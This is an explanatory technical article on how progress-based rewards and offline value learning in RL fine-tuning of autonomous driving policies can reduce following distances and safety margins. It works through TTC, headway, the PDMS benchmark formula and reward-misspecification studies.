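# How progress rewards can erode safety margins in fine-tuned driving policies

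## How driving policies are trained, and what a safety margin is

A driving policy is the learned function that turns what an automated car senses into a planned path or a control command. The car it drives is called the ego vehicle. Developers usually train a policy in two stages. In the first, imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce recorded human driving. In the second, fine-tuning, developers train the same policy further, usually by reinforcement learning (RL), which shifts it towards plans that earn a high numerical reward.

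Many of these rewards increase with distance covered. A policy can often cover more distance by following more closely, braking later or passing nearer to other road users. These behaviors reduce the safety margin, the spare time or distance before a conflict, even when the policy doesn't hit anyone. Margin erosion is a fall in that margin after fine-tuning, whether or not collisions rise.

### From human logs to a reward

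Two Toyota researchers, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), trained a policy in both stages for *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They began with nuScenes, a public collection of recorded human drives, and sorted the human paths into 4,096 typical trajectories. Their policy takes in images from several cameras and the car's speed and steering angle, then gives each trajectory a probability. Imitation training raises the probability of trajectories like the one the human drove. They then tested the imitation-trained policy in ordinary traffic in a photorealistic simulator, where it collided in 73.0% of episodes and completed 34.1% of the route on average.

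A policy trained to copy good drivers can still drive badly. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the self-driving company Waymo. First, collisions are so rare in human driving logs that imitation discourages them only indirectly, and the policy has few examples of what to do when one is near. Second, once the policy drives by its own outputs, it drifts into situations that are missing from the logs, where its errors can compound. Reinforcement learning can penalise collisions directly through the reward, and it trains the policy on the situations its own driving leads to.

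Another motive, which has less to do with safety, is to correct slow driving. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes its imitation-trained planner as close to the human path but low on progress, and the obvious remedy is to reward distance. Developers also can't simply leave progress out of the reward, because a planner penalized only for collisions might avoid them by moving very slowly. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) gives this reason for including progress.

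A driving example illustrates the basic terms of RL. The ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 m behind a car doing 15 m/s. The *state* is the situation at that moment, including positions, speeds and the road ahead. An *action* is a plan, such as "hold 20 m/s for four seconds" or "ease down to 15 m/s over two seconds and stay there". The *policy* gives each possible action a probability in each state. The *reward* is a number assigned to the outcome. In *CorrectionPlanner* it equals the rate of progress if there is no collision, and −1 if there is one. Over four seconds, holding speed covers 80 m and slowing covers 65 m, so if 80 m counts as full progress, holding speed earns 1 and slowing earns about 0.81. The lead car moves 60 m in that time, so neither plan causes a collision, but holding speed leaves a gap of 10 m while slowing leaves 25 m.

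The *return* is the sum of rewards from the present moment onwards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Noguchi and Yamamoto set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten decisions ahead keeps about 35% of its weight. The return should reflect the danger of the 10 m gap, because if the ego vehicle keeps its speed, it hits the lead car two seconds later. Whether that collision counts against the earlier plan depends on the kind of feedback used in training.

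### What feedback the policy receives

The literature uses "offline" and "closed-loop" loosely and sometimes confusingly. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes its training in short replayed scenes as offline RL, while Ye and colleagues use "closed-loop feedback" for a rather similar arrangement. It is clearer to sort the methods by what the policy receives after it proposes an action.

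**Offline reinforcement learning** uses a dataset that is complete before training starts. Each record holds a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the state that followed. Noguchi and Yamamoto collected theirs, including crashes, by running deliberately noisy versions of imitation-trained policies in the simulator. A second network, the critic, learns a value Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with high values.

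This feedback accounts for later consequences, since a crash late in a record lowers the value of the decisions that led to it. But the dataset contains consequences only for actions that somebody took. For every other action, the policy depends on the critic's estimate, which can be far too high. Many methods therefore use pessimism, which means assigning a low value to actions that the data cover poorly. In simulation, Noguchi and Yamamoto's main fine-tuned version collided in 51.1% of the ordinary-traffic episodes and completed 52.8% of the route. Neither figure measures how much of a gap the car kept. Their reward had no progress term. It gave points for staying close to a human-like path and deducted 10 for a collision or for leaving the road or route.

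**Log-based fine-tuning** starts from a recorded scene. The policy proposes several plans, a simulator plays each one out for a few seconds, and each plan gets a score. Ye and colleagues begin with an imitation-trained planner, score its plans with PDMS (the NAVSIM benchmark's combined score), and use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to reinforce the plans that score above their group's average. Gao and colleagues use the same algorithm on two-second scenes in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Their reward penalises straying from an expert's path and overlapping with another vehicle, and it includes no bonus for distance.

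In this setup, the policy gets a computed score for any plan it proposes, including plans that nobody ever drove, so it doesn't need a critic to estimate the score. But it never encounters the situation that its plan creates. In the example scene, the four-second scoring window ends with the ego vehicle 10 m behind a slower car, and the next two seconds don't affect the score unless it includes a term for the safety margin.

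In **closed-loop reinforcement learning**, the policy chooses an action, the simulator moves the car, and the policy chooses again from the new position. *AXE* (2026), a competition entry, trains its policy first by imitation on real driving logs, then with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard RL algorithm, in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. The reward at each step is route completion multiplied by lane alignment, minus penalties. A collision or a departure from the road ends the episode. The policy now has to respond to the 10 m gap, and if it brakes too late, the penalty results from its own earlier choice.

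That gives the fullest feedback of the three, but it also takes the most computation. Noguchi and Yamamoto chose a fixed dataset partly because photorealistic rendering and retraining after each change of reward both take heavy computation. Peng and colleagues avoid an external simulator by having one model predict the movements of everyone in the scene. But they study the simulated traffic that developers use to test a planner, so their results apply only indirectly to the ego vehicle.

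### Measuring the margin

Let d be the gap from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the lead car's rear bumper, v the ego vehicle's speed and u the lead car's speed. Three measures recur in the literature:

- **Time to collision (TTC)** = d / (v − u) when v is greater than u, and infinite otherwise. The traffic researcher Hayward proposed it in 1972 as the time two vehicles need to collide if they keep their present speed and path.
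- **Time headway** = d / v, the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the present gap.
- **Clearance** = the shortest distance between the outlines of two road users. Behind a lead car it is simply d; beside a cyclist it is the sideways distance.

For the scene above, TTC is 30 / (20 − 15) = 6 s, headway is 30 / 20 = 1.5 s and clearance is 30 m. The table shows the plan that holds 20 m/s. Its last column assumes that the lead car suddenly brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² and that the ego vehicle, after a delay, brakes equally hard. The ego vehicle then needs a gap of at least v × delay + (v² − u²) / (2 × 6).

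| Time into the plan | Clearance | TTC | Headway | Longest delay without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 6 s | 1.5 s | 0.77 s |
| 2 s | 20 m | 4 s | 1.0 s | 0.27 s |
| 4 s | 10 m | 2 s | 0.5 s | none; even instant braking is too late |

The collision count is zero in every row. A thin margin leads to a collision only when something else happens, such as the lead car braking hard, and ordinary driving logs contain few such events. A policy could therefore follow half a second behind the lead car, instead of a second and a half, through many recorded scenes with no change in its collision rate. Road-safety researchers had the same problem with crash records. They adopted TTC and similar "surrogate" measures because, as *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) explains, near-crashes are much more frequent than crashes. A low TTC is associated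 with a higher probability of collision, but it is not itself a probability. It is the time until the vehicles would collide if nobody changed speed.

The measures can also disagree. Suppose the lead car speeds up to match the following car's 20 m/s when the gap is 10 m. TTC becomes infinite, but headway stays at half a second, which is tailgating. Mamdoohi, Zavareh and colleagues compared several indicators and found that almost all conflicts flagged by TTC also had a headway below the critical threshold, but a considerable number of events that were risky by headway looked safe by TTC. TTC is also insensitive to sideways risk, according to *Criticality Assessment Method for Automated Driving Systems by Introducing Fictive Vehicles*, so clearance is needed to measure the risk of close passing. Headway also has a limitation, since it doesn't account for the lead car's speed.

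Conventions also differ between papers. *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) subtracts a vehicle length to get the bumper gap, as the formula above does. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines headway as the time until one vehicle reaches the position of the other. If both positions refer to the front bumper and the lead car is 4.5 m long, the headway in the example is about 1.7 s instead of 1.5 s. A difference of 0.2 s between two papers may therefore come only from their definitions.

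Margin erosion is hard to detect with many benchmarks because they reduce the margin to pass or fail. In *NAVSIM* (2024), the TTC subscore is 1 by default and drops to 0 if TTC falls below a threshold at any moment of the simulated plan. Two plans that stay above the threshold get the same subscore, even if one has twice the TTC of the other. *RefineDrive* (2026) criticizes binary safety checks for the same reason, and adds the smallest clearance and TTC margins along the path to its reward. An unchanged TTC subscore is therefore weak evidence that the margin held. Average TTC in seconds, which Gao and colleagues report, is much more informative.

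### Open loop, closed loop and the other traffic

Tests, like training methods, differ in whether a policy's decisions affect the situations it faces next. In *nuPlan*, Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) distinguish open-loop from closed-loop evaluation. In open-loop evaluation, the policy plans from a recorded state, and the test scores the plan without using it to move the car. In closed-loop evaluation, a controller follows the plan, and the next decision starts from wherever the car ends up. In an open-loop test, small reductions in the gap a policy keeps can't add up over successive decisions, because each new plan starts from the gap the human driver kept.

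Four resources supply much of the data and many of the scores in this field:

- nuPlan is a dataset and simulator for planners, with 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore in the version that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe.
- NAVSIM is a benchmark of about 115,000 demanding recorded scenes, in which the policy plans once and a simulator carries out that plan for four seconds.
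- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds 570 hours of recorded traffic, with a focus on how road users interact.
- AlpaSim is NVIDIA's open-source research simulator, which turns real driving logs into scenes and, as *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains, renders new camera images from the car's simulated position at every step.

NAVSIM falls between the two kinds of test. Its developers compared 151 planners on 396 scenarios and found that PDMS tracked closed-loop scores better than the older measure, distance from the human path. They also warn that a high PDMS does not always mean a high closed-loop score, because the benchmark leaves out reactions and accumulating errors. The benchmark also does not penalize the ego vehicle for being hit from behind, so the room the vehicle leaves for traffic behind it hardly affects the score.

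The remaining choice is how other road users behave. In replayed traffic, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. Peng and colleagues point out that a planner that brakes earlier than the human did may get hit from behind as an artefact of replay. Replay makes sense only while the ego vehicle stays near the recorded path, and *DriveMLP* (2026) ends a training episode when the car strays too far from it.

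In nuPlan's version of reactive traffic, other vehicles follow the centre of their lane and set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple car-following rule, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their logged movements. This removes many false collisions, but it probably also hides some that would happen in real traffic. If the car behind always brakes for the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle isn't penalized for cutting in close.

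The choice of traffic model can change scores substantially. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM vehicles with learned ones that behave more like human drivers, and replayed the original human drives in both kinds of traffic. On one test set, the human drives scored 75.86 among IDM vehicles and 94.25 among the learned ones. A rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored 91.64 and 90.62 respectively, so it beat the human drives by nearly 16 points in IDM traffic but lost to them in learned traffic.

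## What a progress-favouring reward pays for

Developers can check a reward before training a policy on it by scoring a few plans by hand. The scores rank the plans and show how much risk a plan can add for extra distance and still score higher. If that ranking differs from the one people want, the reward is misspecified, and a policy that learns it perfectly can still drive badly.

### Wrong weight, wrong measure, wrong scope

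*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) compares the proxy reward, which the policy trains on, with the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. It distinguishes three kinds of mismatch between the two.

In *misweighting*, the proxy counts the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a driving reward might count both distance and near-misses but deduct too little for a near-miss.

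A proxy with the *wrong measure* ("ontological" in the paper) replaces the intended quantity with a different one. For example, a city that wants less congestion might reward high average speed instead of short journey times. Higher average speed usually comes with shorter journey times, but not always.

A proxy has the *wrong scope* when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets. Similarly, a driving reward that covers only the first four seconds misses a crash in the sixth.

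Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies on each proxy, mostly varying the size of the neural network, and scored them by the true reward. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable. In four of those five cases the fall was sudden, because networks above a certain size showed a different kind of behaviour.

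Four of the proxies concern traffic. The policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, and the true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy that deducted too little for acceleration did no harm. The other three each lowered the true reward abruptly. One deducted too little for lane changes, one replaced commute time with average speed, and one measured speed only near a merge.

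In the average-speed case, when the network was small, the automated car merged onto the highway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but it also raised average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck there. In the traffic setting, letting a policy choose its acceleration in finer steps also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

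The true reward in these experiments concerns journey time and smoothness, so they don't measure safety margins. The researchers also made these proxies faulty on purpose, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The most important finding for driving is that in most of the settings, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across ordinary behaviour, yet training still made them diverge. The exception was the average-speed proxy, which had a negative correlation. So the fact that good drivers also tend to make good progress is weak evidence that a policy trained for progress will drive well.

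### The crash rate at which driving beats parking

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving for such faults, ten of them in detail. They also proposed eight checks, most of which need no training run.

| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for habits, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of outcomes? | 13 of 19 papers clearly did this |
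| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much crash risk? | All 9 did, by a wide margin |
| Does a trained policy exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases; one racing policy stuck to the track centre at the expense of a better line |
| Is a wanted outcome missing? | Example: a reward for progress that ignores the passengers' comfort |
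| Does the reward count an outcome twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the paper describe the whole training problem? | 1 of 10 did |

Failing any of the top four checks means that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the others is a warning.

The second check compares the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to compute both totals, and in seven of those nine the crashed car scored higher, because the points it earned on the way exceeded the penalty for crashing.

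The third check measures how rare crashes must be before driving scores better than staying parked. Let G be the total reward for a trip and p the probability that the trip succeeds. The indifference point is the value of p that satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose a reward gives one point per kilometre and deducts K points for a crash. Parking earns 0, a successful 10 km trip earns 10, and a crash halfway earns 5 − K. The equation then gives p = (K − 5) / (K + 5). Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

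km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length,

where the 0.5 accounts for the half trip before the crash. In this example the answer is exactly K kilometres. With a penalty of 100 points, driving beats parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 km. To demand fewer than one crash per 100,000 km, the designer must set the penalty at 100,000 times the reward for a kilometre. If K is below 5, even a certain crash halfway scores better than staying parked.

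By this measure, none of the nine published rewards required safer driving than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old's in the United States. Even under the strictest of them, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still score better than a parked car. The human figure is rough, since it is the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group multiplied by an estimated 37-fold increase in risk from alcohol, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply.

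The nine papers date from 2017 to 2020, and their rewards mostly add up points and deductions. PDMS, which Ye and colleagues use for fine-tuning, treats crashes differently.

### The PDMS formula

*NAVSIM* defines the score of a single scene as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

*ReactDrive* (2026) still uses this formula with the same weights. NC and DAC are gates, so a zero in either wipes out everything the plan earned elsewhere. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the exact rules for the five terms:

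- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the plan causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, could cover without colliding or leaving the road. It cannot exceed 1.
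- TTC is 1 if the lowest time to collision stays above 0.9 s, and 0 otherwise. Ten times per simulated second, the scorer projects the ego vehicle forward at constant speed and heading, in steps of 0.3 s, and checks whether it hits anything.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and similar quantities stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

The gates' scores don't depend on severity, so hitting a pedestrian at speed and letting one corner of the car leave the drivable area both score zero.

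The NAVSIM team took the weights from PDM-Closed and a 2023 planning competition, and considers them robust because the top three entries in its own challenge would have been the same with equal weights. This is a reasonable defence for a benchmark, which scores planners that are already finished. When PDMS is used as a training reward, however, the weights also determine how training changes the policy.

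### What extra progress is worth

Consider a plan that passes both gates, the TTC check and the comfort check. With EP at 0.8, it scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.917. A faster plan with EP at 0.9 scores 0.958 if it passes the same checks. Now suppose that the faster plan has a probability q of causing a collision that scores zero. The two plans have the same expected score when

(1 − q) × 0.958 = 0.917, so q = 4.3%.

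At any lower risk, the faster plan has the higher expected score. For a collision with a traffic cone, which halves the score instead of reducing it to zero, the break-even risk is 8.7%.

A single simulated plan either collides or doesn't, but the probability of a collision matters because the policy must choose a plan before the other road users' movements are known, and because training averages the score over many similar scenes. If slightly bolder driving raises EP by 0.1 in all of these scenes and causes a crash in 3% of them, the average score rises.

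Progress (EP) and the TTC check both have a weight of 5, so a policy that gains 0.1 in EP could fail the TTC check in an additional 10% of scenes and keep the same score. Giving all the weighted terms equal weight would not change this tradeoff, and would lower the break-even crash risk only to 3.4%.

These calculations apply to individual scenes and to probabilities within them. They don't work on the averages in a results table, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against reconstructing PDMS from such averages.

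The parking test also applies to PDMS. A stationary car that passes every check has an EP of 0 and scores 7/12, or 0.583, while a car that makes full progress scores 1. Driving therefore scores higher on average than standing still as long as fewer than 41.7% of attempts end in a zero-scoring crash. If full progress in the scene is 40 m, the break-even point under Knox and colleagues' formula is one crash every 76 m.

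The figure describes how PDMS ranks plans when safety and progress conflict. Usually there is a safe plan that makes as much progress as the risky one, and the safe plan scores higher, so the figure is not a prediction of how often policies trained on PDMS will crash.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes one exception for stationary cars. If neither the plan nor PDM-Closed can cover more than 5 m, the scorer gives full progress to any plan that passes the gates. A car in a standing queue therefore loses nothing by waiting.

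The Extended PDM Score (EPDMS), a newer version, adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights. In the form given in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), the weighted part also includes lane keeping and a second comfort term, so the weights sum to 16 instead of 12. The same improvement in EP, from 0.8 to 0.9, then offsets a crash risk of 3.2%. It still offsets 10 percentage points of TTC failures because the EP and TTC weights haven't changed.

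### Why margin above the threshold is free

A policy can make more progress by accepting a higher risk of failing a check. It can also do so by reducing its safety margin without failing any check, and PDMS does not penalise that.

In the earlier car-following example, holding speed covers 80 m and ends with a 10 m gap, while slowing down covers 65 m and ends with a 25 m gap. If 80 m counts as full progress and both plans pass the comfort check, their scores differ only in progress. Both also pass the TTC check, since the lowest TTC when holding speed is 2 s, well above 0.9 s. Holding speed scores 1, and slowing down scores (5 × 0.81 + 7) / 12, or about 0.92. The formula doesn't distinguish a 10 m gap from a 25 m gap, so the plan with the smaller gap scores higher because it covers more distance.

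Zhu and colleagues express the general argument with the chain rule. Let τ be the lowest TTC during a plan, h(τ) the subscore that it earns, and S the total score. With the other terms held fixed,

∂S/∂τ = ∂S/∂h × h′(τ).

When both gates pass, the rate at which the score rises with τ is the weight of the TTC term, 5/12, times the slope of the subscore h. Since h equals 1 for every τ above 0.9 s, that rate is zero there, and a plan whose lowest TTC is 6 s gains nothing over one whose lowest TTC is 1 s. Progress still adds 5/12 of a point per unit of EP until EP reaches 1. Any change that turns spare TTC into distance therefore raises the score, however small the gain in distance.

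A car can meet this threshold with a very small gap. If the ego vehicle is closing on the lead car at 5 m/s, a TTC of 0.9 s corresponds to a gap of 4.5 m. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, that gap is a headway of less than a quarter of a second. Once it has matched the lead car's speed, it can follow even more closely and still meet the threshold, provided the lead car doesn't brake. The reward also has no separate penalty for low sideways clearance. A car that passes a cyclist on a parallel course with 20 cm to spare meets the threshold too, because the two never touch in the forward projection.

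Two things limit the trade of safety margin for progress. Distance beyond full progress earns nothing, so a policy has no reason to reduce the gap further once EP reaches 1. Failing the TTC check also loses 5/12 of a point, as much as the entire range of EP, so in a scene with a known outcome, extra progress can at best offset the loss. PDMS therefore protects the 0.9 s threshold fairly well but does nothing to preserve any margin above it.

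A policy that exactly copied the human drivers in NAVSIM's training scenes could improve its score almost only by making more progress. Dauner and colleagues report that these drivers average 100 out of 100 on both gates and on TTC, 99.9 on comfort and 88.0 on progress. Filtering explains part of this pattern, because the benchmark leaves out scenes in which the human driver scored below 80. Without the filter, the drivers average 97.9 on TTC and 84.7 on progress, which is still their lowest subscore.

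Zhu and colleagues also tested whether PDMS misses differences in driving behaviour. PDMS gives no weight to driving direction, so they built 42 pairs of trajectories that matched closely on every scored property. One trajectory in each pair followed its lane, and the other ran an average of 8.8 m against the direction of traffic. The mean difference in PDMS within the pairs was about 0.00002. Planners also failed the comfort check in only 0.14% of cases across the NAVSIM tests they ran, so nearly all differences in smoothness went unrewarded. These tests don't cover TTC, but the formula is enough to establish that PDMS doesn't reward a wider TTC margin. Whether a policy gives up that margin also depends on its training and the scenes it sees.

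### Why rewards include progress at all

Removing the progress term would encourage the slow driving mentioned earlier. Without EP, the weighted part of PDMS becomes (5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 7, and a stationary car that passes the checks gets the maximum score of 1.

Very heavy crash penalties can also teach a policy to stay still. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a policy crashes often early in training, so it may correctly learn that it is too unsafe to drive and get stuck at not moving. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Fine-tuning already does the first to some extent, because it starts from an imitation-trained policy. The risk of stalling is therefore a weaker reason for lenient crash penalties in fine-tuning than in training from scratch.

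Progress also belongs in the reward as a goal in itself, because people use cars to get somewhere. Knox and colleagues accept trading one real goal against another, as long as the weights are right, but they point out that distance is an imperfect measure of arriving. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway to their destinations makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, and they would much rather use the second.

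Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, tested the effect of leaving out the progress term. Their planner, ZTRS, chooses among 16,384 fixed trajectories and learns from a computed reward without copying the human driver in each scene. They trained it with three versions of the EPDMS reward. The first contained only the safety terms, among which they count lane keeping. The second added progress, and the third added both progress and comfort. The table gives simulator scores out of 100 on NAVSIM's standard test scenes.

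| Terms in the reward | No at-fault collision | TTC check | Progress | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 96.3 | 63.3 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 97.8 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 97.0 | 84.1 | 85.3 |

The planner with only safety terms didn't stall, but it made much less progress. Adding the progress term raised EP by 20.5 points. Zhu and colleagues note that reported progress can also rise because more plans pass the gates, but the pass rates hardly changed here, so the planner must have covered more ground.

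The extra progress came with almost no loss on the measured safety terms. The collision score fell by 0.2 points, and the TTC score rose by 1.5. When Li and colleagues added comfort, the collision and TTC scores fell by 0.6 and 0.8 points. These differences may be partly chance, since two training runs of the full version that differed only in their random starting point ended 0.2 EPDMS points apart.

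The ablation is good evidence that a planner needs some reward for moving, and that such a reward doesn't have to cause more collisions or TTC failures. It is much weaker evidence about margins, because its TTC column only shows how often the planner stayed above the threshold. Li and colleagues show one scene in which ZTRS, trained with the progress term, gives a cyclist more room than the human driver did. This is a single selected example, but it shows that a progress reward doesn't make a planner pass close every time.

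## How offline value learning can spend the margin

A reward that ignores spare headway leads to closer following only if training also finds and favors it. In offline reinforcement learning, this can happen because the data contain almost no crashes, because the critic overvalues driving that the data don't cover, or because training copies the boldest recorded drivers more than the others.

### From a driving log to a policy

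In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) built a dataset from about 200,000 nine-second scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, roughly 500 hours of driving. The recordings give each car's position ten times a second but not its controls, so Guillen-Perez calculated the acceleration and steering angle that would move the car from each position to the next. Each step became a *transition*, which consists of a state, an action and the next state.

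A log of human driving contains no rewards, so the developer must label every transition with one. Guillen-Perez's label rises with speed along the route and falls with sideways drift, harsh acceleration and fast turning. It also falls quadratically as the TTC to a vehicle ahead drops below 2.5 s. In the earlier car-following example, the ego vehicle starts with a TTC of 6 s, so if it holds its speed, the TTC penalty begins after 3.5 s.

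Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024), in *AD4RL*, label recordings from US Highway 101 differently. They reward speed up to a desired value, penalise accidents, and add a term for the distance d to the car ahead:

min(0, 1 − (s\*/d)²).

Here s\* is a safe distance that grows with speed and with how fast the ego vehicle is closing on the car ahead. If s\* is 22 m, a 30 m gap incurs no penalty and an 11 m gap incurs a 3-point penalty before weighting. Unlike a TTC penalty, this term still applies when both cars travel at the same speed.

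The Bellman update then moves the critic's Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′). Repeating this update carries a penalty backwards through the record, multiplying it by γ at each step.

Discounting shrinks a future penalty quickly when the time steps are short. Guillen-Perez uses a γ of 0.95 with ten steps a second. In the car-following example, the car that holds its speed hits the lead car after six seconds, so the collision penalty keeps less than 5% of its weight. The TTC penalty starts earlier, so it keeps about 17%.

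The last step, policy extraction, turns the estimated values into a driving policy. In *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a simulated agent trained to walk city sidewalks takes the action with the highest estimated value. Guillen-Perez trains a separate network to produce high-value actions. Other methods imitate the logged actions but give more weight to those with better estimated outcomes.

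### Progress at every step, crashes almost never

Suppose following at a short headway instead of a long one earns g extra points of progress and raises the probability of a crash by p. If the reward subtracts K points for a crash, the expected reward is g − pK higher for the short headway. When p is 1 in 100,000 and K is 200,000 times g, this difference is −g, so the reward correctly ranks the long headway higher. But if the log contains no crashes, the difference in the critic's data is +g.

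Raising the crash penalty doesn't help if the log contains no crashes, because every transition gets the same label whether the penalty is 10 points or 10 million. A designer can still pass Knox and colleagues' parking test this way. If human drivers crashed once every 10,000 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 500-hour dataset would have about a 5% chance of containing a crash.

A log that does contain a crash can make the risk look too high. If one of 1,000 examples of close following ends in a crash, the estimated risk is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the true risk assumed here. A critic trained on this log might avoid ordinary headways.

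Developers can label conditions that precede crashes and are common enough to appear in the data, as Guillen-Perez and Lee and colleagues do. They can also collect crashes in simulation. For the nuScenes experiments, Noguchi and Yamamoto made 12 passes over the training scenes. They started a new run every three seconds of each scene and ended it if the car crashed or left the road or route. Runs lasted an average of 11.3 frames under a mildly noisy planner and 7.6 under a policy that chose its plans at random.

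When the data includes crashes, the size of the penalty does matter, but a larger one isn't always safer. Noguchi and Yamamoto tested their policies in 20 safety-critical scenes, in which another vehicle approaches from the side or front, or stands in the ego vehicle's path. Policies trained with a penalty of 5 points collided in 46.2% of these tests, compared with 28.1% for 10 points and 37.2% for 20 points. Raising the penalty from 10 to 20 points also cut route completion in ordinary traffic from 46.5% to 34.5%.

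### Values for driving that nobody recorded

The dataset may not contain the Bellman target's next action, a′, in the next state, in which case the critic has to extrapolate its value.

Even if the critic's guesses are right on average, a policy that picks the plan with the highest rating tends to pick an overrated one. Suppose that ten unrecorded plans each have a true value of 5, and the critic independently rates each one at 4 or 6 with equal probability. In 99.9% of cases, at least one plan will be rated 6, and the policy will pick an overrated plan.

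The error also accumulates. If each choice adds an overestimate of ε, the Bellman update passes it back to the preceding step, where another choice adds ε again. In the simplified case where every step has an equally attractive overestimate, the bias b satisfies b = γ(b + ε), so it settles at γε / (1 − γ). That is 9ε when γ is 0.9 and 19ε when γ is 0.95. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't correct the estimate, because the policy never tries the overrated plan and sees the poor result, as it would in a simulator.

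A progress reward can bias value estimates towards fast driving, which random errors alone don't do. If the recorded headways range from 1.2 to 2.0 s and the shorter ones earned more reward, a network may extrapolate that trend to 0.5 s. The extrapolation can't be checked against the data because no recorded driver followed that closely.

Noguchi and Yamamoto's experiments show how much damage a policy can do when it takes actions the data doesn't cover. Their fine-tuning normally includes an imitation term that keeps the policy near a human-like path interpolated from the original recordings. Without that term, collisions in the safety-critical scenes rose from 29.9% to 87.3%, route completion in ordinary traffic fell from 52.8% to 21.6%, and average jerk more than tripled. The policy got worse at both safety and progress rather than trading one for the other. An ordinary driving test would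 quickly catch a failure like this, but it could miss a policy that follows slightly too closely.

### When the bolder drivers are in the data

A policy can lose margin without any error in the critic, and without a single action that a human didn't take. Let μ(a|s) be the share of logged drivers who chose action a in state s. The advantage A(s, a) is the value of that action minus the average value in that state. One common way to improve on the logged drivers is to choose a new policy π that maximises

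Σ π(a|s) A(s, a) − β Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s) / μ(a|s)].

The first sum rewards actions with a high advantage. The second measures how far π has moved from the logged behaviour, and the temperature β sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to add up to 1, gives

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) × exp(A(s, a) / β).

The new policy keeps each logged action but multiplies its share by exp(A/β).

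Suppose that in similar traffic 20% of logged cases follow at 1.2 s and 80% at 2.0 s. The shorter headway earns more progress, so its advantage is 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. Its weight is then exp(2), or about 7.4 times the weight of the longer headway. Its new share is

0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.65.

Close following has gone from a fifth of cases to about two-thirds. The average headway has fallen from 1.84 s to 1.48 s, which at 20 m/s is a loss of about 7 m. The result depends heavily on β:

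| Temperature β | Share following at 1.2 s | Average headway |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting (the log itself) | 20% | 1.84 s |
| 2 | 29% | 1.77 s |
| 1 | 40% | 1.68 s |
| 0.5 | 65% | 1.48 s |
| 0.25 | 93% | 1.25 s |

If developers recorded the new policy's driving and repeated the procedure on those recordings with β still at 0.5, the share would rise from 65% to 93%, assuming the advantage stayed the same.

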